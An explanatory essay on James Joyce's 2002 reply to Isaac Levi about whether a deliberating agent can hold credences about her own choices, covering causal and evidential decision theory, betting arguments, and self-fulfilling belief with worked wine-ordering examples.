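# James Joyce's 2002 reply to Isaac Levi on predicting one's own actions

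## What did Levi object to, and does causal decision theory need self-prediction?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Its standard method uses numbers for how probable a person thinks various states of the world are and how good or bad each result would be for her. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also assign a probability to her own choice. Isaac Levi, of Columbia University, held that she should not do so while she is still choosing. James M. Joyce, of the University of Michigan, answered him in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002).

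A dinner example from Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) illustrates the disagreement. Someone is choosing between red and white wine and is leaning towards the red. Her companion can think it 70% likely that she will take the red, and she could have thought so herself yesterday. Levi held that she has to do without any such probability while she is still deciding. Joyce thought that she can have one, and that a person who sees herself as free must have one.

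A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An act credence is a person's credence, while she is deciding, that she will perform a particular one of her present options. Joyce calls this an "act probability", and Hájek calls it an "option-credence".

### Two ways to value an act

The expected utility of an act is the average of how good its result would be in each way the world might be, weighted by probability. The probabilities have to take account of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

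There are two accounts of how the act should bear on the probabilities. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It values an act A by

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) u(A,K).

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. It values A by

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A,K).

K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the philosopher David Lewis's term for a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and she usually does not know which. Σ means adding up the terms for all the hypotheses. P(K) is her credence in K, and P(K|A) is her credence in K given that she does A. The utility u(A,K) measures how good things would be for her if she did A and K were true. The formulas differ only in their weights. The evidential formula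 uses P(K|A), which reflects what the act would indicate about K, while the causal formula uses P(K).

Suppose the diner considers two dependency hypotheses. In the first, red wine would give her a headache but white would not, and in the second, neither would. Her credence in the first is 0.2. Red is worth 10 to her without a headache and −5 with one, and white is worth 6 either way. Then U(red) = 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 7 and U(white) = 6, so she should have the red.

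The choice of formula makes no difference here, provided that ordering red gives her no evidence about her headaches. It does make a difference in Newcomb's problem, the standard example, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. The million is in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box, and otherwise the box is empty. She knows all this. Evidential decision theorists usually take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

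### What Levi's thesis forbids

Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of this claim, one much stronger than the other. According to the Weak Thesis, an agent making a choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero," to the options. According to the Strong Thesis, the agent "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them. Under the Weak Thesis, the diner can think she is 70% or even 99% likely to choose the red, but she cannot be certain. The Strong Thesis rules out any such estimate. Versions of the Weak Thesis have had many defenders. Rabinowicz names Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as the foremost defenders of the Strong Thesis, which is the one Joyce disputes.

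Levi agreed with the substance of the Strong Thesis, though he reworded it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he called the Weak Thesis false. He gave a counterexample that he considered trivial, which is that the diner can be certain she will take either the red or the white, and this is already a prediction about her choice with probability 1. His more substantial objection is that an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1. A sequence in which it doesn't converge to one half has probability 0 but could still happen. Levi therefore restated the weak form in terms of what he calls serious possibility. On his version, while the diner deliberates, each of her options must be compatible with everything she is certain of, and an option with probability 0 can meet that requirement.

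Most people call an option available if the agent can choose it. The restatement shows that Levi also requires the option to be compatible with everything the agent is certain of. If the diner is certain that she will not order the white, it is not available to her in his sense, even if she could easily ask the waiter for it.

Levi argued that a deliberating person should not assign credences to the acts she is choosing between, because of how credences are used to evaluate bets and acts. His thesis is therefore prescriptive, unlike Rabinowicz's Strong Thesis, which describes what an agent does. Levi's main argument concerns which bets on her own choice she would accept. He denied ever having claimed that she cannot have such credences, or that she contradicts herself merely by having them.

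The ban covers only present options. In a 1991 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi lets an agent predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. So on Tuesday the diner may think it 70% likely that she will order the red on Saturday. When she begins to decide on Saturday, she must give up that estimate, although she has forgotten none of the evidence behind it. Rabinowicz thought this loss needed explaining. The best explanation he could offer on the defenders' behalf was a modular picture of the mind, in which the estimate survives in the part that forms beliefs but never reaches the part that chooses. Hájek objects that credences should change only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate is not evidence about which wine one will order.

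The ban on credences about one's own choice also rules out credences about other events. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a credence to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying either. The same holds for anything he takes his choice to be a sign of, which matters for causal decision theory.

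### The order of the exchange

Spohn came first, writing in a 1977 article that act credences play no part in decision making and that it would be absurd to suppose people have them. Levi, who credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the strong thesis, defended it in papers from 1989 on and gathered the main ones in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). Joyce published *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* in 1999, and Levi wrote a sixteen-page review of it in the *Journal of Philosophy* the next year, according to Philosophie.ch's bibliography of Levi. Joyce's article followed in 2002, the same year as Rabinowicz's. In his 2007 paper, written for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, Levi answers Rabinowicz point by point and lists nothing by Joyce in the references.

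### Does the theory force a prediction?

Levi objected that causal decision theory requires agents to predict their own acts while deliberating, and he held that the two are incompatible. Joyce first replies, in his abstract, that the theory does not require agents to predict their own acts.

Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote the first page of Joyce's article as saying that causal decision theory "requires deliberating agents to make predictions about their own actions", and they present this as Joyce's own view. In the abstract, those words state Levi's charge, which Joyce goes on to reject. The mistake is easy to make because Joyce does end by arguing that a free agent must have beliefs about what she will do. But that argument is about what it takes to be an agent, while his first reply concerns only what the theory needs in order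 to rank acts.

The formula supports his reply, because P(A) does not appear in U(A). The diner's 7 for red and 6 for white were calculated from her credence about headaches and her liking for wine, without using the probability that she would order either.

Joyce made the point for both theories at once, with what he called the General Equation. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, reproduces it:

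Exp(A) = Σ P(S || A) u(o[A,S]).

S ranges over states of the world, and o[A,S] is the outcome of doing A in state S. The double bar means "on the supposition that" and leaves open the kind of supposition. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, explained that the equation becomes the evidential formula if one supposes A as one would on learning that A is true, and the causal formula if one imagines what would happen were A done. When the states are dependency hypotheses, imagining the act done does not change her credences in them, because the act does not affect how outcomes depend on acts. P(K || A) therefore equals P(K).

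Evidential decision theory needs act probabilities if P(K|A) has its textbook definition, P(K & A) divided by P(A). Without any P(A) there is no ratio, and therefore no V(A), as Spohn pointed out in 1978. But the ratio need not change when P(A) does. If the diner thinks she is 70% likely to order red, and gives 0.14 to ordering red and being headache-prone, the ratio is 0.2. If she thinks red is 30% likely and gives 0.06 to the pair, it is still 0.2. Joyce means this when he writes that act credences "wash out" of the calculation.

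Rabinowicz answers that conditional probability need not be a ratio. One can take it as basic, so that an agent has a credence in K given A but no credence in A. This leaves gaps in her credences, and he requires only that one could fill them without contradiction. Liu and Price quote Frank Ramsey, the founder of the theory of credence, writing in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". Hájek argues independently for the same idea, on the ground that the probability of a proposition given itself ought to be 1 even when the proposition has no probability of its own. But Richard Jeffrey, who built the best-known version of evidential decision theory, gave every proposition an unconditional probability, acts included, and Rabinowicz concedes that one would have to weaken Jeffrey's axioms considerably. Levi was content with this outcome.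 He thought the theories that could survive his ban were those that use no probabilities except those of consequences given acts.

He did not think that causal decision theory survives it, and Hájek, no friend of the ban, supplies a reason. U(A) contains no P(A), but it does contain P(K), and sometimes a person cannot have the second without the first. Change the wine case so that a fancy for red is a sign of being prone to headaches. The diner's credence in the headache hypothesis is 0.3 given that she orders red and 0.1 given that she orders white. By the rules of probability,

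P(headache hypothesis) = 0.3 × P(red) + 0.1 × (1 − P(red)).

If her credence in the headache hypothesis is still 0.2, she is committed to an act credence of exactly 0.5 for red. The act credence now affects the ranking. If it rises to 0.7, her credence in the headache hypothesis rises to 0.24 and U(red) drops from 7 to 6.4. If she becomes certain that she will order red, U(red) drops to 5.5, which is less than the 6 she gets from white. Under Levi's ban she has no act credence, so she has no credence in the headache hypothesis and therefore no value for U(red).

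In his 2007 paper, Levi directs this objection at people who deny that causal decision theory conflicts with his thesis. He writes that they must explain how the theory's recommendations ever differ from those of Leonard Savage's older expected utility theory, in which acts and states are independent.

Joyce later allowed for such cases. In the slides of a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, he says that an agent should not act on her expected utilities until they reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause, and that this can include evidence about what she is likely to do. His first reply to Levi therefore holds more narrowly than the abstract suggests. The formula does not include an act credence, and an agent can apply it without one when her choice gives her no evidence about the state of the world. If her choice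 does give her such evidence, she can do without an act credence only by having no definite view of how strong the evidence is.

### Two worries Joyce grants

On pages 79 and 80 of the 2002 article, which Liu and Price quote, Joyce takes up the worry that agents who have credences about their own acts might treat "I am likely to do A" as a reason to do A. He agrees that such reasoning is "always fallacious". For example, a diner's belief that she will probably order the red wine gives her no reason to order it. But he thinks the problem does not require a ban on act credences. It is enough that an act's probability plays no part in calculating the expected utility of that act or any other, and under the General Equation it plays none.

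The headache case is not a counterexample to this, because the diner is using evidence in the ordinary way. She infers a fact about her body from her likely choice, then uses that fact to predict what red wine would do to her. Askell describes a harder case, in which a man enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts, himself included. His prediction of his own act is part of what he cares about, so it enters the calculation through u, the measure of how good the result is, and consulting it does not look like a fallacy. He will either predict his act wrongly or fail to do what he prefers. His position is odd, but Joyce's reply does not show that the man reasons badly, and "always" looks too strong if it is meant to cover him.

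The other worry is that acts would no longer be distinct from states. In Savage's scheme, as Levi describes it, states have probabilities but no utilities, consequences have utilities but no unconditional probabilities, and acts have expected utilities but no unconditional probabilities. If "I order the red" has a probability, it begins to look like just another fact about the world, such as "the red is corked". Jeffrey accepted this and treated acts, states and consequences alike, which Levi counted against him. Joyce wanted to keep the distinction. He answers that act credences may have other roles in decision making even if they do not enter into the utilities of acts. Acts and states can then be distinguished by how their probabilities are used, since only the probabilities of states serve as weights in calculating expected utility. Joyce still has to explain what the other roles of act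 credences are, and the one he cared about most was their role in causing the act itself.

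## Does Levi's betting argument rule out beliefs about one's own choice?

Levi's main argument against act credences relies on a common way of measuring a person's beliefs, by how she would bet. Take a bet that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose someone would be equally willing to buy or sell this bet for $90. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, 90/200, or 0.45. Rabinowicz, who uses these figures, explains why one might treat this number as her credence. If she thinks rain is 45% likely, the bet is worth 0.45 × $200 = $90 to her on average, so she should buy it for anything less and sell it for anything more.

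Ramsey built his theory of credence on this idea in 1926. He thought that the strength of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, not the strength of the feeling that comes with it. He also thought that we are in a sense betting all our lives. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. Theorists often count prices and prizes in units of utility instead of money, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

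### From a bet to a certainty

Levi applied this method to a choice that a person is in the middle of making. Suppose the diner knows that red wine will not give her a headache, so that red is worth 10 to her and white is worth 6. While she is deciding, her companion offers her a bet that pays 5 if she orders the red. She now has four options, since she can combine either wine with taking or refusing the bet. Their values depend on what the bet costs:

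| Option | Bet costs 3 | Bet costs 5 | Bet costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with the bet | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Red, without the bet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| White, with the bet | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| White, without the bet | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At any price below 5, her best option is to take the bet and order the red. At exactly 5, she gains nothing from the bet, but taking it and ordering the red is still as good as any other option. Above 5, she should refuse the bet. The most she would pay for a prize of 5 is therefore 5, so by Levi's reasoning her betting rate for ordering the red is 1.

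If her betting rate is her credence, she has a credence of 1 that she will order the red, and Levi infers that she must be certain of it. She is then certain that she will not order the white, so by the weak form of his thesis, the white is no longer available to her and the red is her only option.

An option is admissible if it is available and the principles of rational choice do not rule it out. Those principles ought to rule out the white, because it is worth less than the red, but the white is already unavailable when they are applied. The same happens if the list also has a rosé that is as good as the red. The diner should then pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will order either the red or the rosé, so she must be certain that she will not order the white. In each case, every available option is admissible. Levi objected that principles of choice should at least sometimes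 rule out an available option, and he gave up act credences so that they could. He did not think it incoherent for someone to see herself as having only one option.

His step from a credence of 1 to certainty is doubtful by his own standards, since he used the example of the endlessly tossed coin to distinguish the two. He thinks the diner's case is different because she would pay the whole prize for her bet, not an infinitesimal amount less. But on the usual calculation, a bet that the coin will land heads half the time in the long run is also worth its whole prize, so the price does not distinguish her case from the coin's.

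Levi's calculation also covers only buying the bet, whereas the betting rate should be the price at which the diner would take either side. Suppose she sells the bet to her companion for 4.5, so that she must pay out 5 if she orders the red. She can then order the white, pay nothing and end up with 10.5, which is better than the 10 she gets from red without a bet. She would sell at any price above 4 and buy at any price below 5, so every price in between counts as fair and there is no single rate. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, make the general point that there are too many fair bets on an act under one's own control. Levi could avoid the problem in this example by limiting the prize to at most 4, the difference in value between the wines, which would make the rate 1 for both buying and selling.

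### Spohn's bets

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, had already used bets to argue against credences about one's own acts, but he concluded that people have no betting rates for their own acts. He says that whether someone accepts such a bet depends "only on his gain", meaning the prize minus the price.

Rabinowicz gives an example that can be adapted to the two wines. Suppose the diner values the red at 10 and the white at 6, and is offered a bet that she will order the white. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the gain of 5 raises the value of ordering the white to 11, so she should take the bet and order the white. If it costs 4 and pays 6, the gain of 2 raises that value only to 8, so she should refuse the bet and order the red. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if she had a betting rate for ordering the white, she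 would treat the two bets alike.

Rabinowicz replies that Spohn has assumed too much. The diner will want the bet with a gain of 5 only if she is confident that she would then order the white. If she is certain of this because she is certain of her own rationality, she already has the certainty about her choice that the weak form forbids. Rabinowicz therefore rebuilds the argument so that she needs only to think it probable that she would order the white. Being offered a good enough bet on the white then makes her think she is more likely to order it. A betting rate should not depend on whether anyone has offered a bet, so her credence cannot be a betting rate.

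But this version would also apply to later choices. On Tuesday, a large enough bet on Saturday's wine would change what the diner expects to order, yet Levi allows her to have credences about Saturday's order. One could still measure her belief on Tuesday with a bet she was sure to forget immediately, because it would not influence her on Saturday. This does not work for a choice she is making now, since she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her present options, and he concludes that credences are not always betting rates.

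### Hard to measure

Joyce gave Levi the same kind of answer. In his abstract he blames "a flawed model of the measurement of belief", and on pages 86 and 87, which Liu and Price quote, he grants that one cannot measure a person's credences about her own acts by offering her bets in the usual way. He thinks this makes those credences hard to measure but not incoherent.

Other beliefs are also hard to measure with bets. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. The price he would pay for the bet reflects how likely he thinks he would be to sleep if he had made it. Ramsey, in a passage quoted by Rabinowicz and Eriksson, compares this difficulty to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which changes the field.

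The bet on the red has a similar effect. Suppose the diner thought it 70% likely that she would order the red before her companion mentioned any bet. Once he offers the bet, she can secure the prize by ordering the red, so she would pay 4.9 for a prize of 5. That price shows what she would do if she had the bet, but it doesn't show that she was 98% confident of ordering the red before he spoke.

Rabinowicz also objects that Levi prices the bet together with the act, when he should price the bet on its own. He compares a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but is not willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, suppose the diner is 90% sure that she will order the red, with or without the bet. A bet that pays 5 if she does is then worth 4.5 to her on its own, a betting rate of 0.9. The rate of 1 comes from pricing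 the bet on the assumption that she also orders the red.

Levi replied that this changes the example. In his version, taking the bet and ordering the red is a single option, and she is sure she will carry it out if she chooses it. If the bet is "on its own", the wine must not be hers to choose, perhaps because her companion is ordering for both of them. She can then have a credence about which wine she will get, but she is not deliberating about it. Levi's reply fairly describes the offer he had in mind. But he also grants the point Joyce needs when he adds that a deliberating person's betting rate for an act, if she has one, "does not reveal a degree of belief" that she will do it.

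Betting rates are even harder to equate with degrees of belief when the options are equally good. Rabinowicz points out that if the red and the white were both worth 10, the diner would pay as much as the prize for a bet on either one. Her betting rate would be 1 for the red and 1 for the white, but she can't be certain of ordering each. Levi answers that no rational person would pay full price for both bets. But Rabinowicz's diner may take only one of them, and she would pay full price for whichever she took. Her willingness to pay shows only that she could win either bet by ordering that wine, not which wine she expects to order.

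Rabinowicz found one arrangement that could measure an act credence in principle. The diner agrees to a price and a prize without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Until she knows, the agreement gives her no extra reason to order either wine. Suppose her credence in ordering the red is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 7, neither side gains or loses on average. At a price of 6, the buyer gains 1 on average and the seller loses 1. If she judges the agreement by whichever side is worse, she will accept it only at 7, so the price as a fraction of the prize matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will require, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, could lead her to decline. The method is of little practical use, but it supports Joyce's claim that act credences are hard to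 measure.

### Levi's answers in 2007

In his 2007 paper, Levi explained that his argument had always assumed that a person's credence equals her betting rate. He admitted that he had not said so explicitly in either of his two presentations of the argument, and he did not blame Rabinowicz for missing it. He thought act credences were "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in deliberation, but not that they were incoherent. In his view, credences were for calculating the expected value of one's options, and a person could not use act credences to do that.

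Levi's betting argument doesn't work against someone who denies that credence equals betting rate, as Joyce does. Levi and Joyce agree that a person's credences about her own acts should not affect how she evaluates her options. Joyce calls these credences "a kind of epiphenomena" (p. 98, quoted by Liu and Price), though he thinks they help explain how a decision leads to an act. Levi and Joyce still disagree about whether such credences must help evaluate acts to be worth having.

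Levi was willing to measure strength of belief in other ways. He favoured a method based on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, in which degrees of belief help a person decide what to accept as true and are not used to calculate expected value. His ban covers probabilities because he thinks their purpose is to guide choices. Hájek thinks their main purpose is to record how uncertain a person is, and that guiding choices is secondary. The diner is uncertain which wine she will order, so on his view a credence can record that uncertainty even if it doesn't help her choose.

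Hájek also objects on the basis of Levi's own pragmatism, which held that a change of view needs a justification in terms of the goals of inquiry. If the diner had a credence on Tuesday about Saturday's wine, she would need such a justification for dropping it when she starts to decide. Levi can reply that the credence would be useless to her in deciding, but as Rabinowicz points out, a useless belief may be harmless. The vacuity argument was meant to show that the belief does harm, but it does not show this without the betting assumption.

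### Could the argument do without bets?

Levi might try to reach the same conclusion by assuming directly that a rational person is certain she will choose rationally. Hájek rejects this because a person could be wrong about the facts that determine whether she is rational. Even if she is certain that she is rational now, she may suspect that she will slip when she chooses. The diner could think that red is clearly better and still see a small chance of ordering the white by mistake. The white would then remain available in Levi's sense, and the principles of choice would have an option to exclude.

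Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational. Someone comparing two complicated mortgages can be sure that she will take the cheaper one, but she isn't certain which one she will take until she works out which is cheaper. One could reply that an ideally rational person would see the answer at once. Hájek responds that such a person would have nothing to deliberate about, so the thesis should be that "rationality crowds out deliberation". This objection has less force in Levi's own example, where the diner has already worked out that red is worth 10 and white is worth 6.

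The objection that does apply there concerns Levi's sense of "available". Hájek thinks that the diner can still order the white and that the principles of choice can still apply to it, for instance to confirm that she is right to prefer the red. Rabinowicz calls Levi's use of the word controversial and mentions a milder alternative, on which an act is not an option for someone if she believes that she would not do it even if she gave it serious thought. If the diner is sure that she will not order the white only because she does not plan to consider it, the white would still be an option on the milder view.

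Hájek has another, weaker objection. If two wines are equally good, both are admissible, yet the diner still faces a real choice between them. She might even decide by tossing a coin, and have a credence of one half that she will choose each wine. Levi can accept that the principles sometimes exclude no options, since he objects only that act credences would make this happen every time. But his argument then gives her no reason to avoid act credences when all her options are equally good.

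### If credences are defined by bets

Liu and Price argue that Joyce's reply is not available to someone who defines credence as Ramsey did. In Ramsey's model, as they read it, having a credence means being disposed to choose some gambles over others. Ordering the red is itself a gamble if the diner does not know whether it will give her a headache. To measure her credence that she will order it, one would have to offer her a second gamble that paid one amount if she ordered the red and another if she didn't. But this only attaches a reward to one of the wines, so her response might show which amount she prefers, but not how likely she thinks she is to order the red.

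They compare the model to a bank of switches that a person can set on or off as she likes. Each switch stands for a gamble, and the pattern of settings reveals her credences about the world. The pattern can't reveal a credence about how she will set a switch, because that is what she is choosing. On this definition, the term "act credence" has no meaning, rather than referring to a credence that exists but can't be measured.

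Liu and Price do not think this settles the matter for every kind of agent. They imagine someone who carries a digital assistant that uses his past purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what he will do. If the person and the assistant count as a single agent, that agent has credences about its present options. In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they defend what they call a valid core of the crowding-out thesis and trace some of the disputes about it to differences in terminology.

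Defining credence by bets also causes problems beyond act credences. Hájek can be confident that he will fall asleep although he would bet on it only at a low price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that such cases count against the definition, because a belief should track the truth as well as guide action. They also think it arguable that Ramsey meant bets only as a way of measuring belief, since he called the method "fundamentally sound" but "necessarily inexact". If so, one could accept his method and still give Joyce's reply. Spohn's 1977 article also begins by arguing that credence can be a meaningful notion even if nobody can define it by observable choices.

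Ramsey had another reason, independent of bets, for treating present acts differently. In 1929 he wrote that a person deciding whether to act does not face "an intellectual problem", because she has the power to determine whether she will act and is not trying to discover it.

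## Why does Joyce say a free agent must have beliefs about her own choice?

Liu and Price think Joyce agrees with Ramsey that a person who is deciding has the power to settle what she will do. But Joyce also thinks she can't use this power without having beliefs about her own decision. He argues for this in response to a worry that he attributes to Spohn on page 98 of the 2002 article. The worry is that if act credences (degrees of belief about one's own acts) play no part in evaluating acts, decision theorists seem to have no reason to keep them.

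Joyce distinguishes what justifies an act from what causes it. The diner's taste for red wine and her low credence that it will give her a headache justify ordering the red, but they don't fully explain how she gets from comparing the wines to asking the waiter for one. In his abstract, Joyce holds that the explanation must also include her beliefs about her decision. He says she can't see herself as entirely free unless she believes that deciding to order the red will cause her to order it. She also has to form beliefs about what she is deciding in order to reach a deliberate decision.

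### From decisions to acts

Joyce writes A for an act and dA for the decision to do it. Suppose a diner must order either the red wine or the white. If A is ordering the red, then d¬A is deciding on the white. The decision and the act are different events, since the diner could decide on the red and then say "white" by a slip of the tongue.

Joyce's condition of Efficacy excludes such slips. An agent satisfies it if she is sure that deciding on an act will cause her to do it, and that deciding against it will cause her not to. For Joyce, this is what it is to regard an act as under one's control. It follows that P(A|dA) = 1 and P(A|d¬A) = 0. If the diner is also sure that she will decide one way or the other, then by the law of total probability

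P(A) = P(A|dA) P(dA) + P(A|d¬A) P(d¬A) = 1 × P(dA) + 0 × P(d¬A) = P(dA).

So if her credence that she will decide on the red is 0.7, her credence that she will order it is also 0.7. Joyce concludes that a ban on credences about acts would also rule out credences about decisions, which he calls "essential ingredients in the causal processes that result in deliberate actions".

Liu and Price ask why the agent must have a credence in dA at all. Someone can be certain that a lamp will light if she presses the switch without having any view about whether she will press it. If we take conditional probability as basic, the diner can likewise be certain that deciding on the red would lead to the red, and have no credence that she will decide on it. Efficacy shows that if she has a credence about her decision, she has one about her act, but it doesn't show that she has either. To show that she does,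 Joyce relies on an account of what happens when a person deliberates.

### How a decision forms

On page 97, Joyce describes deliberation as a gradual change in what the agent believes she will decide. When the red and the white look equally good to the diner, she is equally confident of deciding on each. As the red starts to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. She usually stops deliberating when she is certain of one decision, and becoming certain is how she makes up her mind.

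In his 2009 talk, Joyce gave an example of a rule for these changes, using a model from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent multiplies her credence in each option by the option's value, then divides by the average value of all her options, weighted by her current credences. Suppose the red is worth 10 to the diner, the white is worth 6, and she begins with a credence of 0.5 in each. The average is 8, so her credence in the red becomes 0.5 × 10/8 = 0.625. The average is now 8.5, so the next step raises her credence to 0.74, followed by 0.82 and 0.89. After ten steps it is above 0.99. Her credence approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the decision corresponds to the limit of the process.

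Her credences do not affect the values of 10 and 6, which fits Joyce's view that being likely to do something is no reason to do it. Her starting credence also does not affect where she ends up. If she usually orders white and begins with a credence of only 0.2 that she will order red, her credence still reaches about 0.98 after ten steps.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce sees that this looks like wishful thinking. The diner has learned that the red is the better choice for her, so she believes she will choose it. People are not usually entitled to believe that something will happen just because it would be good.

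Joyce replies that a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling, meaning that holding it makes it true. Here he follows Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Anscombe pointed out that beliefs are meant to fit the world, while intentions are meant to make the world fit them. Velleman argued that some beliefs do both. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) recounts an example Velleman adapted from Anscombe, in which a doctor says which room a nurse will take a patient to. The nurse treats the remark as an instruction, so the doctor would be right whichever room he named. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible things "without risk of being wrong".

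Joyce thinks the diner has the same freedom about her decision. Whether she believes she is deciding on the red or the white, she is right. He extends this idea to partial belief. The more confident she becomes that she will decide on the red, the more evidence she has that she will, because her confidence helps bring about the decision. Her credence can therefore follow her preferences and still match her evidence at every moment.

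In Velleman's version, the belief is about the act and causes it, because people want to know what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect to do. In Joyce's version, as Fernandes reads him, the belief is about the decision, and forming the belief is making the decision, much as saying "I promise" is making a promise.

Fernandes objects that someone can be justified in holding a belief even if she wasn't justified in forming it. A boy called Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he believes he will get for Christmas, within reason. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he comes to believe he will get a toy bear, he will be right and will have good evidence that he is right. But before he forms the belief, he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train. According to Cormik and Edelszten (2023), Gregory Antill has similarly questioned how far the prospect that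 a belief will fulfil itself can justify it.

The objection is a good one against a person who simply picks a belief, but it is weaker against Joyce's gradual model, because the diner has evidence that Carlo lacks. In the 2009 talk, Joyce called act credences during deliberation "just predictions about future behavior". He based them on the assumptions that finding an act better strengthens the motive to do it, that present motives indicate final ones, and that people tend to do what they are most motivated to do. If the diner accepts these assumptions, learning that the red is worth more to her is evidence that she will decide on it. She can raise her credence on that evidence, without any special freedom to believe what she likes.

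But this defence creates a problem for Joyce, because a companion who knew the diner's tastes could make the same prediction from the same evidence without deciding anything. Joyce therefore still needs a reason to think that the diner's prediction becomes a decision when it reaches certainty.

### Predicting a decision without making it

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) gives cases in which predicting an outcome differs from deciding on it. She is arguing against the idea, inherited from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view, but the cases also bear on Joyce and Levi. She says we answer different questions when we predict and when we decide. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks at evidence, such as how good her opponent is. If she is thinking of throwing the match and asks whether to lose, she looks for reasons to lose. She may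 end up expecting to lose either way, but she has decided to lose only in the second case.

Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, tells her that she will adopt, and she trusts her friend enough to be confident of it. She still hasn't decided, because she does not yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. Fernandes uses a similar case directly against Joyce. Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading when her partner tells her that she will decide to go to bed, and she believes it. On Joyce's account, that belief seems to count as her decision, although she formed it by taking her partner's word.

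Joyce could reply that Tamsin believes she *will* decide to go to bed, while a person who has made up her mind believes that she *has* decided. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the earlier stages of his model. When the diner is 70% confident of dA and still comparing the wines, she can't be 70% confident that she has decided. She must be 70% confident that she will decide, which is an ordinary prediction. The claim that believing is deciding could then hold only at the last step.

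Hieronymi also gives a reason to doubt even the weak form of Levi's thesis, which says that an agent can't be certain which option she will take. She thinks a decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it, and that this has little to do with certainty. For example, someone with a 30% chance of developing an unpreventable genetic disease is uncertain whether she will get it, but has nothing to decide. A woman who is certain she will marry her partner still has to decide to, because she is certain of the marriage partly because she is certain of the decision.

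### Setting earlier evidence aside

In 2007, Joyce drew a further conclusion, which he called the evidential autonomy thesis. As Liu and Price report it, someone who sees herself as free while she is deciding doesn't have to fit her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she already had. If the diner has ordered red on eight of her last ten visits, she can ignore that record while she is choosing. In a footnote, Joyce limits this to acts that she is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend only on her decision, and Levi's ban has the same limit. So when she estimates on Tuesday what she will order on Saturday, she can't ignore the record.

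Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilling belief can explain the thesis. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up. But anyone who knows the coin is biased should take the bias into account before the toss. People shouldn't ignore evidence about which sentence will land face up just because that sentence will make itself true.

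The obvious difference is that the diner controls her decision and nobody controls the coin. But this explanation relies on her control, and Joyce had hoped to explain her sense of control partly by her beliefs. Fernandes illustrates the problem with a man who knows that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. He is too frightened of crocodiles to form this belief. The belief would make itself true if he had it, but he doesn't feel free to swim. She concludes that accounts like Joyce's tacitly assume an ability to form beliefs at will.

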